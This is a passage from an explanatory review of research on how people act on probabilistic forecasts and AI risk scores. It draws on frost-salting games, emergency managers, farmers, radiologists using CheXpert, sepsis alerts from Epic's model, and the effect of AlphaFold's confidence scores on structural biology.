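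A statement about the forecasters' confidence may have a similar effect. *Uncertain About Uncertainty* used the same costs in a game about whether to send blankets to alpacas in Peru. Participants saw the possible temperatures as 20 dots, and the experimenters studied how statements of forecaster confidence affected their decisions. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026), which extends this work to forecasts over time, describes earlier evidence that people decide more cautiously when they see both kinds of uncertainty. More caution would help someone who waits until the risk reaches 31%, but not someone who already salts at 10%.

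### False alarms

Students may have stopped following the advice because it often seemed wrong. As with the fruit grower, a low threshold led to many false alarms. With the more accurate forecasts, the computer recommended salting on 42 nights, and 25 of those stayed above freezing. Forecasters worry that false alarms will lead people to ignore warnings. Two proposed remedies are to warn less often and to include the probability.

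LeClerc and Joslyn tested both remedies in an experiment that they published in 2015. It involved 388 students, who each played 60 nights. The penalty was now $5,000, so the threshold was 20%. Some students saw only the temperature. The others also saw advice to salt above a 10, 20, 30 or 40% chance of freezing, and half of these saw the probability as well. Students who were given advice earned $3 if they finished with at least as much game money as the advice would have left them, and another dollar for each further $5,000. The last two columns show the average cost of a night's decision:

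| Computer recommends salting above | False alarms among its recommendations | Advice alone | Advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | $1,042 | $997 |

The best possible average was $920, and students who saw only the temperature averaged $1,084. Advice at the correct threshold closed about a fifth of this gap, and advice that included the probability closed more than half. Students also followed the advice more often when they saw the probability. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% without showing the probability had no significant effect on decisions, trust or how often students followed the advice.

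The experiment provides stronger evidence for adding probabilities than it does against the cry-wolf effect. Even in the best case, more than half of the recommendations were false alarms, so no student received advice that was usually right. LeClerc cites an analysis from outside the laboratory suggesting that most people who evacuate unnecessarily for a hurricane will evacuate again the next time.

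### Emergency managers

Experiments with professionals have tested a narrower question than those with students. *How emergency managers (mis?)interpret forecasts* (Wernstedt, Roberts and colleagues) surveyed 231 county emergency managers in the United States, 63% of whom had at least ten years' experience. The managers responded to hypothetical floods, with no money at stake. Everyone received uncertainty information and only its wording varied, so the survey can't show whether having it improves decisions.

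In one scenario, a flood threatened a community of 1,000 homes. Some managers read that "1 out of every 10 homes" could suffer severe damage, and others read that there was "a 0.1 probability that homes could" suffer it. They then rated how likely they were to activate a costly emergency plan on a seven-point scale. In the first group, 68% chose one of the top three points, compared with 39% in the second. Wernstedt and colleagues regard the two wordings as numerically equivalent and attribute the difference to difficulty with numbers. But the first wording can mean that 100 homes will be damaged, while the second can mean that there will probably be no damage. As with the chance of rain, some managers may have understood the number but disagreed about what it referred to.

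Another result, which is harder to dispute, comes from asking managers to choose between a plan with a certain outcome for 100 homes and a gamble with a 25% chance of saving all of them. When the certain plan was described as saving 25 homes, 65% chose it, but only 9% did when the same outcome was described as the destruction of 75. The California Fire Science Consortium's *Acknowledging the presence of decision biases among emergency managers* (2019) summarises related research by two of the same authors, which also found that experience doesn't remove such biases.

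Managers also face personal consequences that the salting game leaves out. After imagining that they had ignored a forecast and a flood had followed, 64% were worried about their jobs, compared with 18% after imagining that they had prepared for a flood that never came. A manager who fears blame for a missed flood has a reason to act at a lower probability than the county's costs would justify. When asked about the effect of a false alarm, 18% said it would make them less willing to act on a similar forecast, but 48% of those asked about a manager elsewhere expected that effect.

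German emergency responders showed the opposite tendency in a 2015 study by Kox and colleagues, according to *Exploratory Examination of Impact of Uncertainty on Forecast Data Preference* (2019). They understood that forecasts were uncertain but named no single probability at which they would act, and they tended to avoid making decisions when the probability was low. This resembles the students' reluctance just above the threshold, but we can't call it a mistake without knowing the responders' costs.

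### From students to farmers

The salting experiments tested students playing for a few dollars, not farmers or water managers with a livelihood or a city's supply at stake. Other studies partly address this limitation by testing a wider range of people. Morss, Lazo and Demuth, in *Understanding the Use of Forecast Uncertainty Information in Decision Making*, asked about 1,500 people across the United States to make decisions about floods and frost. *Exploratory Examination of Impact of Uncertainty on Forecast Data Preference* credits Morss and colleagues with finding that Americans could interpret forecasts and use them to make well-informed decisions. LeClerc describes an experiment in which Zimbabwean farmers, most with little mathematical schooling, chose between maize and millet and then spun a wheel to decide whether the year was wet or dry. They won small amounts of cash, and their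 choices improved over several rounds.

The objection is stronger when applied to the situation. All the players in Roulston and colleagues' game faced the same nights, and the groups differed only in the forecast information they received, so the extra information can explain the better decisions. But the players were given a calibrated forecast and the costs, and they learned the temperature after every decision. A water manager has to find the forecast, work out the costs and perhaps wait months for the result. Many professionals never use the forecast. Wernstedt and colleagues report that only two of 48 emergency managers in an earlier Oregon survey used seasonal climate forecasts to help decide whether to act before a flood season.

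Farmers change their planting in response to forecasts. In *Long-Range Forecasts As Climate Adaptation*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 250 Indian villages into three groups. One received a forecast, well in advance, of when the monsoon would begin, another received insurance and the third received neither. Farmers who received a worse forecast than they had expected planted substantially less land and spent less on some supplies. Those who received good news planted more and used more supplies. These decisions had real consequences for the farmers, but the trial compared having a forecast with having none, so it doesn't isolate the value of an uncertainty label.

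In 2025, on a far larger scale, India's agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers in 13 states weekly probabilistic forecasts of the monsoon's arrival. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, chose probabilities because farmers, like Richardson's forecast users, have different thresholds for acting. A 30% chance that the first rains will be followed by a damaging dry spell may be too risky for a family that lives off its crops but acceptable to one with another income.

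Unlike the students, farmers know things that a forecast may leave out. In one region, the historical record alone gives a 9% chance that the monsoon will begin in the week after 26 June, but a farmer who can see that it hasn't started yet should put the chance at 42%. A farmer who trusted the 9% would be worse off than one who ignored it, so Aitken and colleagues built this knowledge into their forecasts.

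They also argue against judging forecasts by a single season's harvest or profit. A farmer who buys drought-resistant seed may harvest less in a wet year and still have chosen well. They propose checking instead whether farmers change their decisions, assuming that farmers understand the forecast correctly. The test depends on this assumption because a farmer who misreads the forecast may also change plans. The paper tests the accuracy of the 2025 forecasts, but not how the 38 million farmers responded to them.

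## How clinicians and patients respond to risk scores

Doctors know things about their patients that a risk score leaves out, so a doctor who sets a score aside may have a good reason. This makes it hard to tell when a doctor has misused one. Doctors can ignore a score, reduce it to "high" or "low", or treat an uncertain result as positive. In an experiment, researchers can compare everyone's answers with an agreed standard. Hospital records cover real patients and workloads, but they seldom show why staff made a decision or whether it was right.

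### Radiologists with an AI's probabilities

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested how 227 professional radiologists used an AI's predictions. The radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 former Stanford patients. For each patient, they gave the probability of various abnormalities and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Depending on the round, they saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both.

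The AI, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image. Before starting, the radiologists read about its accuracy, studied its output for 50 example patients and had to answer comprehension questions correctly. Most chest abnormalities have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five chest specialists.

By this standard, the AI ranked patients better than 78% of the radiologists did. When the radiologists saw its probabilities, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%. They also took about 4% longer and were, on average, no more accurate. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

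The AI's predictions made radiologists more accurate when the predicted probability of an abnormality was very low, and less accurate when it was in the middle of the range, which indicates uncertainty. Accuracy also rose among radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, but fell among those who would have been confident that nothing was there. New evidence can't make people less accurate on average if they weigh it correctly, so the radiologists must have been combining the evidence badly.

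### Too little weight, and the same evidence twice

Some of the radiologists read the same patients both with and without the AI. Agarwal and colleagues used these readings to estimate how much weight the radiologists gave to each source:

log(final odds) = 0.88 × log(own odds) + 0.26 × log(AI factor)

The AI factor is the number by which the AI's prediction would multiply the odds if it were independent evidence, in which case both weights should be 1. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the AI factor is 4. If the evidence is independent, the radiologist should then move to even odds, or 50%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist moves to only about 30%.

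The harm came from radiologists treating the AI's estimate as independent of their own when both were based on the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality. A radiologist sees a shadow and estimates 60%, and the AI gives 40%. Since 40% is well above 10%, the radiologist takes it as support and raises the estimate. But if the AI usually gives 70% to X-rays that look this suspicious to a radiologist, 40% is a reason to lower it. Giving the AI too little weight would not by itself make anyone worse off, because the estimate would still move in the right direction.

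Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by what would happen to someone who made this mistake. The last column gives the change in the radiologists' average error when they saw the AI's probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of readings | Change in error |
|---|---|---|
| estimate moves in the wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |
| right direction, but possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
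| right direction, and not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |

The large gains in a quarter of the readings roughly cancelled the smaller losses in the rest.

When the AI gave a probability between 20 and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, although correct reasoning would have lowered them. They were in effect treating an uncertain result as a weak positive. They did lower their estimates when the AI gave a very low probability, so a reluctance to do so for fear of being sued over a missed diagnosis does not seem to explain the error. Paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference.

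This also explains why radiologists with the AI did not beat the AI alone. When the AI was confident of an absence, it did better alone than with a radiologist who only partly believed it. When it was unsure, the radiologists did better than the AI, and better still if they hadn't seen its answer. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most X-rays should go to either the AI or a radiologist alone. An ideal combination of the two would have outperformed 86% of the radiologists. CheXpert dates from 2019, and a stronger AI would probably be unsure about fewer cases.

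### What clinical tools display

The radiologists saw a probability with no indication of how reliable it was, which is common. *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, by Gray, Page and colleagues, reviewed 130 tools that were in clinical use, had been clinically tested or were publicly available. The most common label was a bare probability, used by 68 tools, and only four tools gave an interval around the probability. Only one development team had tested how its tool's "unsure" answers affected decisions.

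Even the bare probability can be ambiguous because, as with the chance of rain, users may not know what the percentage refers to. Gray and colleagues entered an invented patient into a calculator for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, and got "30.9% - low risk". This could mean that 31% of similar patients have the disorder, that the patient has it on 31% of nights, or that it affects 31% of the time spent asleep.

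There is little evidence on how clinicians would use a fuller label. For *Considerations for Visualizing Uncertainty in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, Harrigan, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2021) interviewed five clinicians who treat critically ill heart patients at a children's hospital. The clinicians saw sketches of a display that would give the probability of cardiac arrest in the next ten minutes, with its uncertainty. All five said they would reassess a patient whose risk was rising, however uncertain the score. This is sensible if a check takes a minute and a missed cardiac arrest can be fatal, because even a very low probability of arrest then justifies a check.

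All five clinicians initially preferred a plain band around the line, but it mainly led them to discuss the score. A less familiar design led all five to discuss the uncertainty as well. The study had only five participants and no real patients, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the earlier finding that people's favourite climate graphics were not the ones they understood best.

### Doctors reading intervals

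Because so few risk scores have intervals, the best evidence on how doctors read intervals comes from studies of how they interpret treatment results. For *Crossing the null does not mean "no effect"*, Arnav Agarwal and colleagues surveyed 109 internal medicine doctors, about two thirds of them trainees, at McMaster University in Canada in early 2025. Each doctor used an estimate and its confidence interval to judge whether a treatment had an effect.

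When the best estimate showed a benefit or harm and the interval excluded zero, 81 to 98% of the doctors recognised an effect. When the interval included zero, only 13 to 18% did, and most concluded that there was no effect. None of the doctors' characteristics, such as training, predicted who would answer correctly.

The scoring is debatable, because a doctor might reasonably hesitate to say that a treatment works when the interval includes zero. But saying that it has no effect is a much stronger claim than saying that one isn't sure. If a trial finds 20% fewer deaths, with an interval from 43% fewer to 13% more, a benefit is still far more likely than a harm, going by that trial alone.

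The same habit could lead a doctor to wrongly withhold treatment when using a risk score. The invented patient had a 12% risk of a heart attack or stroke, with an interval from 8.3% to 15.7%, and the doctor's treatment threshold was 10%. A doctor who reasoned as in the survey would withhold the drug because the interval extends below the threshold. Under the cost-loss rule, the best estimate of 12% is enough to justify treatment, unless a further test could settle the matter first. The survey covered only treatment effects, so it doesn't show how often doctors would make this mistake with a risk score.

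### Patients shown a range

Patients may see an interval around a risk score as bad news in itself. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, even if they can choose which colour to bet on. Psychologists call this ambiguity aversion, a dislike of risks whose size is unknown.

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes focus groups that Paul Han, a doctor who studies uncertainty in medicine, and his team held with 48 American adults. Most of them worried more about a colon cancer risk "somewhere between 5% and 13%" than about a risk of 9%, although 9% is the middle of that range. Others worried less about the range or didn't mind either way.

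In a later experiment, Han's team gave some people a single figure and others only a range. The range increased both worry and the perceived risk of cancer when presented in text, but reduced both when shown on a bar graph from 0 to 100%. A follow-up that compared text alone with text plus a graph found no significant difference. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* also reports that a range caused more worry among less optimistic people.

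The effect of a range depends heavily on how it is presented. A range of 5 to 13% takes up a small part of a bar that runs to 100%, which may be why the graph was reassuring. In text, a reader may focus on the 13%. Neither reaction shows that people misunderstood the range, and these studies measured worry rather than decisions about screening or treatment.

A range also gives patients a second uncertainty to understand, besides whether they will fall ill. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids for patients, says that researchers are only beginning to learn how to explain both. Riley and colleagues, who showed how unstable individual risk estimates can be, advise against telling patients about the uncertainty in their risk estimates by default.

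### Scores nobody asked for

Doctors increasingly receive scores they didn't request, because software calculates them automatically or a colleague ordered a test. In *How decontextualised risk information affects clinicians' understanding of risk and uncertainty* (2025), Burns, Shephard and colleagues asked nine general practitioners (GPs) in Cornwall, England, to think aloud about three invented patients. Each patient seemed to be at low risk, and the GPs planned no urgent referrals. The researchers then introduced a result that suggested sepsis, a blood clot in the lung or lung cancer.

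In one invented case, Mrs B was short of breath because heavy periods had made her anaemic, but a blood test for clots, ordered by someone else, was positive. Several GPs said such a result would dominate the consultation, even if they still thought the harmless explanation was more likely. Some described ordering tests or making referrals mainly to protect themselves. Others, including one who said "I just dismiss it", overrode the result.

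The GPs worried about having the score on record. One pointed out that a patient with a sepsis score of five might turn out to have sepsis whether or not anyone had calculated the score, but once it was in the notes, an investigator would ask why the doctor hadn't acted. Like the emergency managers who feared for their jobs after a missed flood, these GPs faced personal consequences separate from the risk to the patient. A score can therefore lead a doctor to act differently even if it doesn't change the doctor's judgment of the patient's condition.

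Nine volunteers are too few to show how common each reaction is. Burns and colleagues also designed every case so that the result conflicted with the doctor's judgement, and didn't say which was right. The interviews are more useful for understanding motives, which hospital records rarely contain.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so hundreds of American hospitals use Epic's model to warn staff about patients who may be developing sepsis. The model calculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and a score above the hospital's cut-off can trigger an alert.

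University of Michigan researchers tested the original version of the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of these, or 67%, and raised alerts for 18% of patients, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Only about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the researchers defined sepsis differently from Epic, which disputed the findings.

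Many of the correct warnings also came too late to be useful. The model's inputs included signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as prescriptions for antibiotics. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes a second test that examined this problem in 77,000 adults. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) gives the model's accuracy as 87% overall, 63% before doctors suspected sepsis and 53% before they ordered a blood culture. These figures measure how well the score ranked patients, with 50% equal to guessing, so they don't contradict the finding that the model missed 67% of cases.

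In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found the same weakness in two emergency departments, where the median warning time was zero minutes. A nurse who dismisses an alert about a patient already on antibiotics does not delay that treatment.

The second version of Epic's sepsis model is better than the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. At cut-offs that caught 60% of sepsis cases, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, and 13 to 26% of flagged patients developed the condition. As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version.

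### What staff did with the alerts

In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared the three weeks before the hospitals' first Covid-19 cases with the three weeks after. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, and the model flagged 21% of patients a day instead of 9%. Many of the flagged patients were seriously ill with a virus, for which the usual sepsis treatment may not be appropriate.

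Doctors complained about the warnings too. Anand Habib, a San Francisco physician, said on a podcast that they appeared two or three times a day (MedCity News, 2021). One patient triggered them because a lung disease had made him breathless and raised his heart rate.

At Yale's hospital system, the model raised over 140,000 alerts in the first ten months of 2023, or about 460 a day. Staff acknowledged 13% of them, according to AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap*. AgileMD sells a rival score, eCART, so it has an interest in the comparison. Staff also didn't necessarily ignore the other 87%, since a nurse can read an alert and check the patient without clicking the button.

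*The Impact of Automated Electronic Surveillance of Electronic Medical Records* reports that a children's hospital passed 244 alerts to the doctor in charge, and only 29 led to an intervention. Alerts about infections from catheters and similar devices led to an intervention 24% of the time, compared with 6% for alerts about newborn sepsis and general deterioration. The doctors had received all of these alerts, so when they didn't intervene, it was usually because they decided not to rather than because they failed to notice.

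Whether the decisions were right depends on how much work it takes to check an alert. Alerts can be worth checking even if most are false, just as the fruit grower should protect the crop on many nights that stay above freezing. But with Epic's second version, staff would have had to evaluate 24 to 69 high scores for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within four hours. If each check took ten minutes, that would be 4 to 11.5 hours of work. Many of the high scores would be repeats for the same patient, so Wong and colleagues recommend silencing further alerts for a while after the first.

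A better score can also reduce the burden. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, compared scores that predict general deterioration in 362,926 hospital stays. eCART caught almost as many deteriorating patients as a simple points system called NEWS, but flagged 36% fewer patients. (AgileMD is among the team's affiliations.)

Some hospitals get a much better response. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes another model, whose alerts went to nurses. The nurses passed on about 55% of them to doctors, and patients whose alerts reached a doctor were more likely to get antibiotics in time. A review, *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, covers TREWS, a system from Johns Hopkins University. It reports that the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower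 when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they didn't.

Neither comparison was randomised. Nurses may have passed on the clearest cases, and clinicians may respond faster on quieter wards, where patients do better anyway. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* cites a review of early warning scores that found only one trial with individual patients assigned at random. That trial found no significant effect on transfers to intensive care.

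### Reducing a score to high or low

Software often simplifies a score before a doctor sees it. *Alert to Action* reports that the sepsis model at Ochsner, an American health system, sorted patients into four risk categories. Only the top two triggered alerts that interrupted staff, to spare them unnecessary alarms. An alert is either on or off, so a cut-off does no harm if it suits the one decision the alert is for.

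Risk categories cause trouble when people use the same ones for several decisions. Rechecking a patient's temperature is worthwhile at a much lower risk of sepsis than starting strong antibiotics, but someone who sees only "medium risk" can't apply both thresholds. Of the 130 tools that Gray and colleagues reviewed, 51 sorted patients into risk levels. Only 35 papers explained how their tool classified patients, and 17 of those used arbitrary cut-offs. One tool labelled any probability below 50% "low risk", which would badly mislead a doctor whose threshold for treatment was 10% if the patient's risk was 40%.

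The same score can also mean different things at different hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with the second version of Epic's model, Michigan would have needed a cut-off of 14, but Emory Healthcare in Georgia would have needed 37. With those cut-offs, a score of 30 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. Each site had adjusted the model to its own past patients, so a doctor who moved between them would have to relearn the scale.

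Treatment guidelines also split a continuous range of risk into two groups. If a guideline recommends a drug above a 10% risk, patients at 9.9% and 10.1% have almost the same prospects but may receive different treatment. A sudden jump in prescriptions at 10% would not prove that doctors had misunderstood the score, because they may be trusting the panel that wrote the guideline to have weighed the benefits and harms. A doctor who refused to depart from the cut-off for a patient with an unusual fear of side effects would be better evidence of a mistake.

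### Results "of uncertain significance"

Genetic testing laboratories report a "variant of uncertain significance" when they find a change in a gene but cannot tell whether it is harmful. They may find one in BRCA1 or BRCA2, for example, where harmful mutations greatly increase the risk of breast cancer. Most such variants that laboratories later reclassify turn out to be harmless, so doctors should generally base treatment on the patient's other risks.

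In a study published in 2017, Allison Kurian and colleagues surveyed American women with early breast cancer and their surgeons. About half of the women with an uncertain genetic test result and no other sign of unusual genetic risk had both breasts removed. Between a quarter and half of the surgeons, depending on how many breast cancer patients they treated, said they managed patients with an uncertain BRCA result the same way as patients with a known harmful mutation.

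The surgeons' answers are stronger evidence than the operations that people treat "uncertain" as "positive". Many women with breast cancer choose to have both breasts removed even after a negative test, so the operations alone don't show that anyone misread the result. In a later study by Kurian's group, the operation was no more common after an uncertain result than after a negative one, but far more common after a test found a harmful BRCA mutation. On that evidence, most patients and surgeons distinguished an uncertain result from a positive one when deciding on surgery.

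### What clinicians know that a score doesn't

The usual defence of doctors who override a score is that they have information it doesn't include. Three of the five clinicians whom Harrigan and colleagues interviewed said they relied partly on a gut feeling, based on things like a patient's colour and sweating. Clinicians also know when a sensor has fallen off. Burns and colleagues note that for diseases such as cancer, a doctor's decision to order a test often predicts the diagnosis better than the result does. A positive result therefore means less when no doctor thought the patient needed the test.

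The radiology experiment supports part of this defence. Among X-rays that the AI gave similar probabilities, radiologists working without it still gave higher probabilities to those that the specialists judged abnormal. Radiologists were also more accurate when they had the clinical history, which the AI was not given. So the radiologists had useful information, but this doesn't mean they were right to give the AI so little weight. When the AI gave a very low probability of an abnormality, they would have done better to accept its answer.

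Hospital records can't easily provide such a test, because treatment changes the outcome. If a nurse overrides a sepsis alert and the patient recovers, the nurse may have been right, or antibiotics prescribed for something else may have stopped an infection. A missed abnormality on an X-ray may also never be found, since patients usually get further tests only if someone suspects a problem.

Access to the AI improved the accuracy of 48% of the radiologists, even though average accuracy didn't change. Neither experience nor skill reliably predicted who would benefit. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Daniel Martin in which radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained the most.

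## What research records show about AlphaFold's users

Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins by experiment. Journals require them to deposit every structure they publish in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, so anyone can see which proteins they studied before and after AlphaFold's predictions came out in July 2021. One structure can take years and cost $100,000 or more, so a laboratory has good reason to choose its proteins carefully. If biologists take AlphaFold's confidence scores into account, they should treat proteins with high and low scores differently.

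Four papers from 2026 look for this difference but disagree about its size and direction. It is hard to tell from any of them whether any users read the confidence scores.

### Why a high score could lead to fewer experiments or more

A good prediction can make an experiment unnecessary. If a laboratory needs only the general fold of a protein, and AlphaFold predicts it with a confidence score of 95, the laboratory might spend its money on another protein.

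A good prediction can also make the experiment easier. About three quarters of recent structures come from X-ray crystallography, in which a detector records how strongly a crystal scatters X-rays in each direction. It doesn't record the phases of the scattered waves, which crystallographers also need to compute the structure. They usually estimate the phases by molecular replacement, which uses the structure of a similar protein as a starting point. Before 2021, somebody had to have already solved that structure by experiment, but now a predicted structure is often good enough.

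Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, show how quickly crystallographers began using AlphaFold predictions as starting models for molecular replacement. Before AlphaFold, they used molecular replacement about 40 percentage points less often for proteins without a solved relative than for other proteins. By early 2024, the gap was below 10 points. When they named a starting model for a protein without a solved relative, it was an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time, compared with about 10% of the time for other proteins.

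So a biologist who respects a high score might do fewer experiments on that protein or more, depending on what they want to know.

### Difference-in-differences

Counting structures before and after July 2021 would mix AlphaFold's effect with the effects of other changes, such as better microscopes and laboratories reopening after the pandemic. Economists often address this problem by comparing how two groups changed, a method called difference-in-differences.

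Suppose laboratories solved 100 structures a year of well-predicted proteins before the release and 150 a year afterwards, while the number for poorly predicted proteins rose from 40 to 50. The poorly predicted group grew by 25% with little help from AlphaFold, so we assume the well-predicted group would also have grown by 25%, to 125, without AlphaFold. AlphaFold's estimated effect is the remaining 25 structures, or 20% more than expected.

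The estimate depends on the assumption that both groups would have grown at the same rate without AlphaFold. Researchers can check whether the groups grew at the same rate in earlier years, but not whether they would have continued to do so after 2021. The estimate also measures growth in one group relative to the other. If laboratories moved ten projects a year from poorly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones, it would be positive even though the total number of structures stayed the same.

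### The average score of the proteins that experimenters solve

Hill and Stein examined 61,638 structures that laboratories deposited between 2017 and early 2024, leaving out near-duplicates and proteins from the Covid-19 virus. For the 52,277 with an AlphaFold counterpart, they looked up the protein's average pLDDT. The mean was 86, and it fell by about one point after the release. That drop is small compared with the standard deviation of 10.5 across proteins, so Hill and Stein see little sign that experimenters moved towards proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly. The number of new structures didn't fall.

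This part of the study is a simple before-and-after comparison, and a small change in an average can hide a larger shift. If half of all solved proteins scored 94 and half scored 78, the average would be 86. For it to drop to 85, the share scoring 94 would have to fall from 50% to about 44%, which would mean laboratories had replaced one in eight of their higher-scoring proteins with lower-scoring ones.

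Qian's *AI in the Lab* (2026) looked within narrow classes of protein and did find a shift. According to Hill and Stein, experimenters moved away from proteins with an average pLDDT above 90, especially those whose structures few other researchers need. They call the shift meaningful but don't give its size. A field-wide average could miss such a shift if laboratories avoided the best-predicted proteins in every class but also turned to a class that AlphaFold generally predicts well.

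Avoiding these proteins makes sense under the cost-loss rule. An experiment will probably correct less when the score is very high, and a correction is worth less when few people are waiting for the structure.

### More structures of well-covered proteins

Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, reach a different result with difference-in-differences. Their data cover 530,495 proteins and 93,522 deposits from 2017 to 2025. Instead of dividing the proteins into two groups, they calculate each protein's coverage, which is the share of its residues with a pLDDT of 70 or more. They then test whether deposits grew faster after 2021 for proteins with higher coverage. The table shows the estimated effect of full coverage compared with none:

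| Kind of deposit | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| all structures | +41% |
| further structures of proteins solved before 2017 | +64% |
| first structure of a protein | −31% |
| first structure in a family of similar proteins | −49% |
| structure with a fold new to the archive | −62% |

The 41% comes from a comparison with proteins that have no coverage and does not measure growth in the field as a whole. Such proteins are very rare, since average coverage is 87%, so comparing ordinary proteins is more realistic. Total deposits grew about 14% more for a protein in the top quarter for coverage than for one in the bottom quarter.

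It is doubtful that AlphaFold caused the whole fall in first structures. When Mohnen and Gans repeated the analysis as if AlphaFold had come out in 2016, they also found a decline, so part of it had started before the real release. The increases in all structures and in further structures did not appear in this test.

The 41% also depends heavily on statistical adjustment. In the raw counts, total deposits rose most for the proteins with the least coverage. Mohnen and Gans attribute this partly to cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen proteins. Improvements unrelated to AlphaFold had made it easier to use this method to solve the structures of large proteins and membrane proteins, which AlphaFold tends to cover less well. To allow for this, they let growth after 2021 vary with seven characteristics of each protein, including its length, its number of earlier structures and whether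 it is a membrane protein. The adjustment is sensible, but it reverses the direction of the result, so the 41% is only as credible as the adjustment. The increase in further structures is more reliable, because these rose most for the best-covered proteins even in the raw counts.

### Unfamiliar proteins

*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) studied whether laboratories turned to less familiar proteins. It tracked 245,396 structures and counted a protein as novel if nobody had deposited a close relative more than a year earlier. The share of novel proteins in the average project had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline stopped after AlphaFold's release, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points higher than if the earlier trend had continued.

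The change was concentrated among proteins with a pLDDT of 70 or more and largely absent below 70. Sun and colleagues had no comparison group for the field as a whole, so they could only show that its falling trend leveled off, which can happen for many reasons. They acknowledge that they can't rule out the return to the laboratory after the pandemic as the cause, but a general recovery should have affected proteins with low scores too.

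They also found no break in the trend among papers that didn't cite AlphaFold. This is weaker support, because a crystallographer with an unfamiliar protein has no solved structure of a related protein to start from. That gives them more reason to use a prediction, and so cite AlphaFold, regardless of why they chose the protein.

### Why the results differ

Two differences between the studies could reconcile Hill and Stein's small fall in the average score with Mohnen and Gans's 41% increase. First, Hill and Stein didn't adjust for the spread of cryo-electron microscopy, and their result fits Mohnen and Gans's own raw counts, where the least-covered proteins gained most. Second, Hill and Stein's data stop in early 2024, while Mohnen and Gans's estimate for further structures became statistically clear only in 2023 and kept growing until 2025.

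Qian's result concerns proteins at the top of the scale. Mohnen and Gans's main analysis counts a protein whose residues all score 75 and one whose residues all score 95 as having full coverage, so a shift in research from the higher-scoring protein to the lower-scoring one would not show up. The choice of cut-off can't fully explain the difference between the findings, since Mohnen and Gans report the same general pattern with other cut-offs. They point instead to the experimental method. The decline that Qian found was in X-ray work, where similar solved proteins were often available and a prediction saved less effort. In Mohnen and Gans's data, the increase was clear for cryo-electron microscopy, at 68%, but the estimated 34% increase for X-ray crystallography could have been due to chance.

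The disagreement about unfamiliar proteins may come partly from the choice of baseline. In an invented example, laboratories solve 100 new well-predicted proteins in 2017, 90 in 2019, 80 in 2021 and 78 in 2023, and 50 poorly predicted ones in each of those years. Difference-in-differences would show a fall in well-predicted proteins after AlphaFold, from an average of 90 to 78, relative to the poorly predicted ones. But if the earlier trend had continued, the 2023 figure would have been 70, so measured against that trend the well-predicted proteins gained. Mohnen and Gans's test with the false release date suggests that a decline of this kind was already under way. The two papers also measure different outcomes, one a protein's yearly chance of getting its first structure and the other the share of projects that are novel.

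The papers therefore don't give a single figure for how strongly experimenters respond to confidence. Together they make it likely that prediction quality affects which experiments get done, and that the direction of the effect depends on whether the prediction answers the laboratory's question or helps it answer a harder one.

### Did anyone read the score?

A good prediction is more useful than a bad one whether or not anyone looks at its confidence score (pLDDT). Suppose 200 crystallographers each try molecular replacement with an AlphaFold prediction without checking its pLDDT. Half are working on well-predicted proteins, and 80 of them succeed, compared with 30 of the other 100. The archive then receives 80 structures whose predictions had high scores and 30 whose predictions had low ones, much as it would if the crystallographers had used the scores to choose their proteins.

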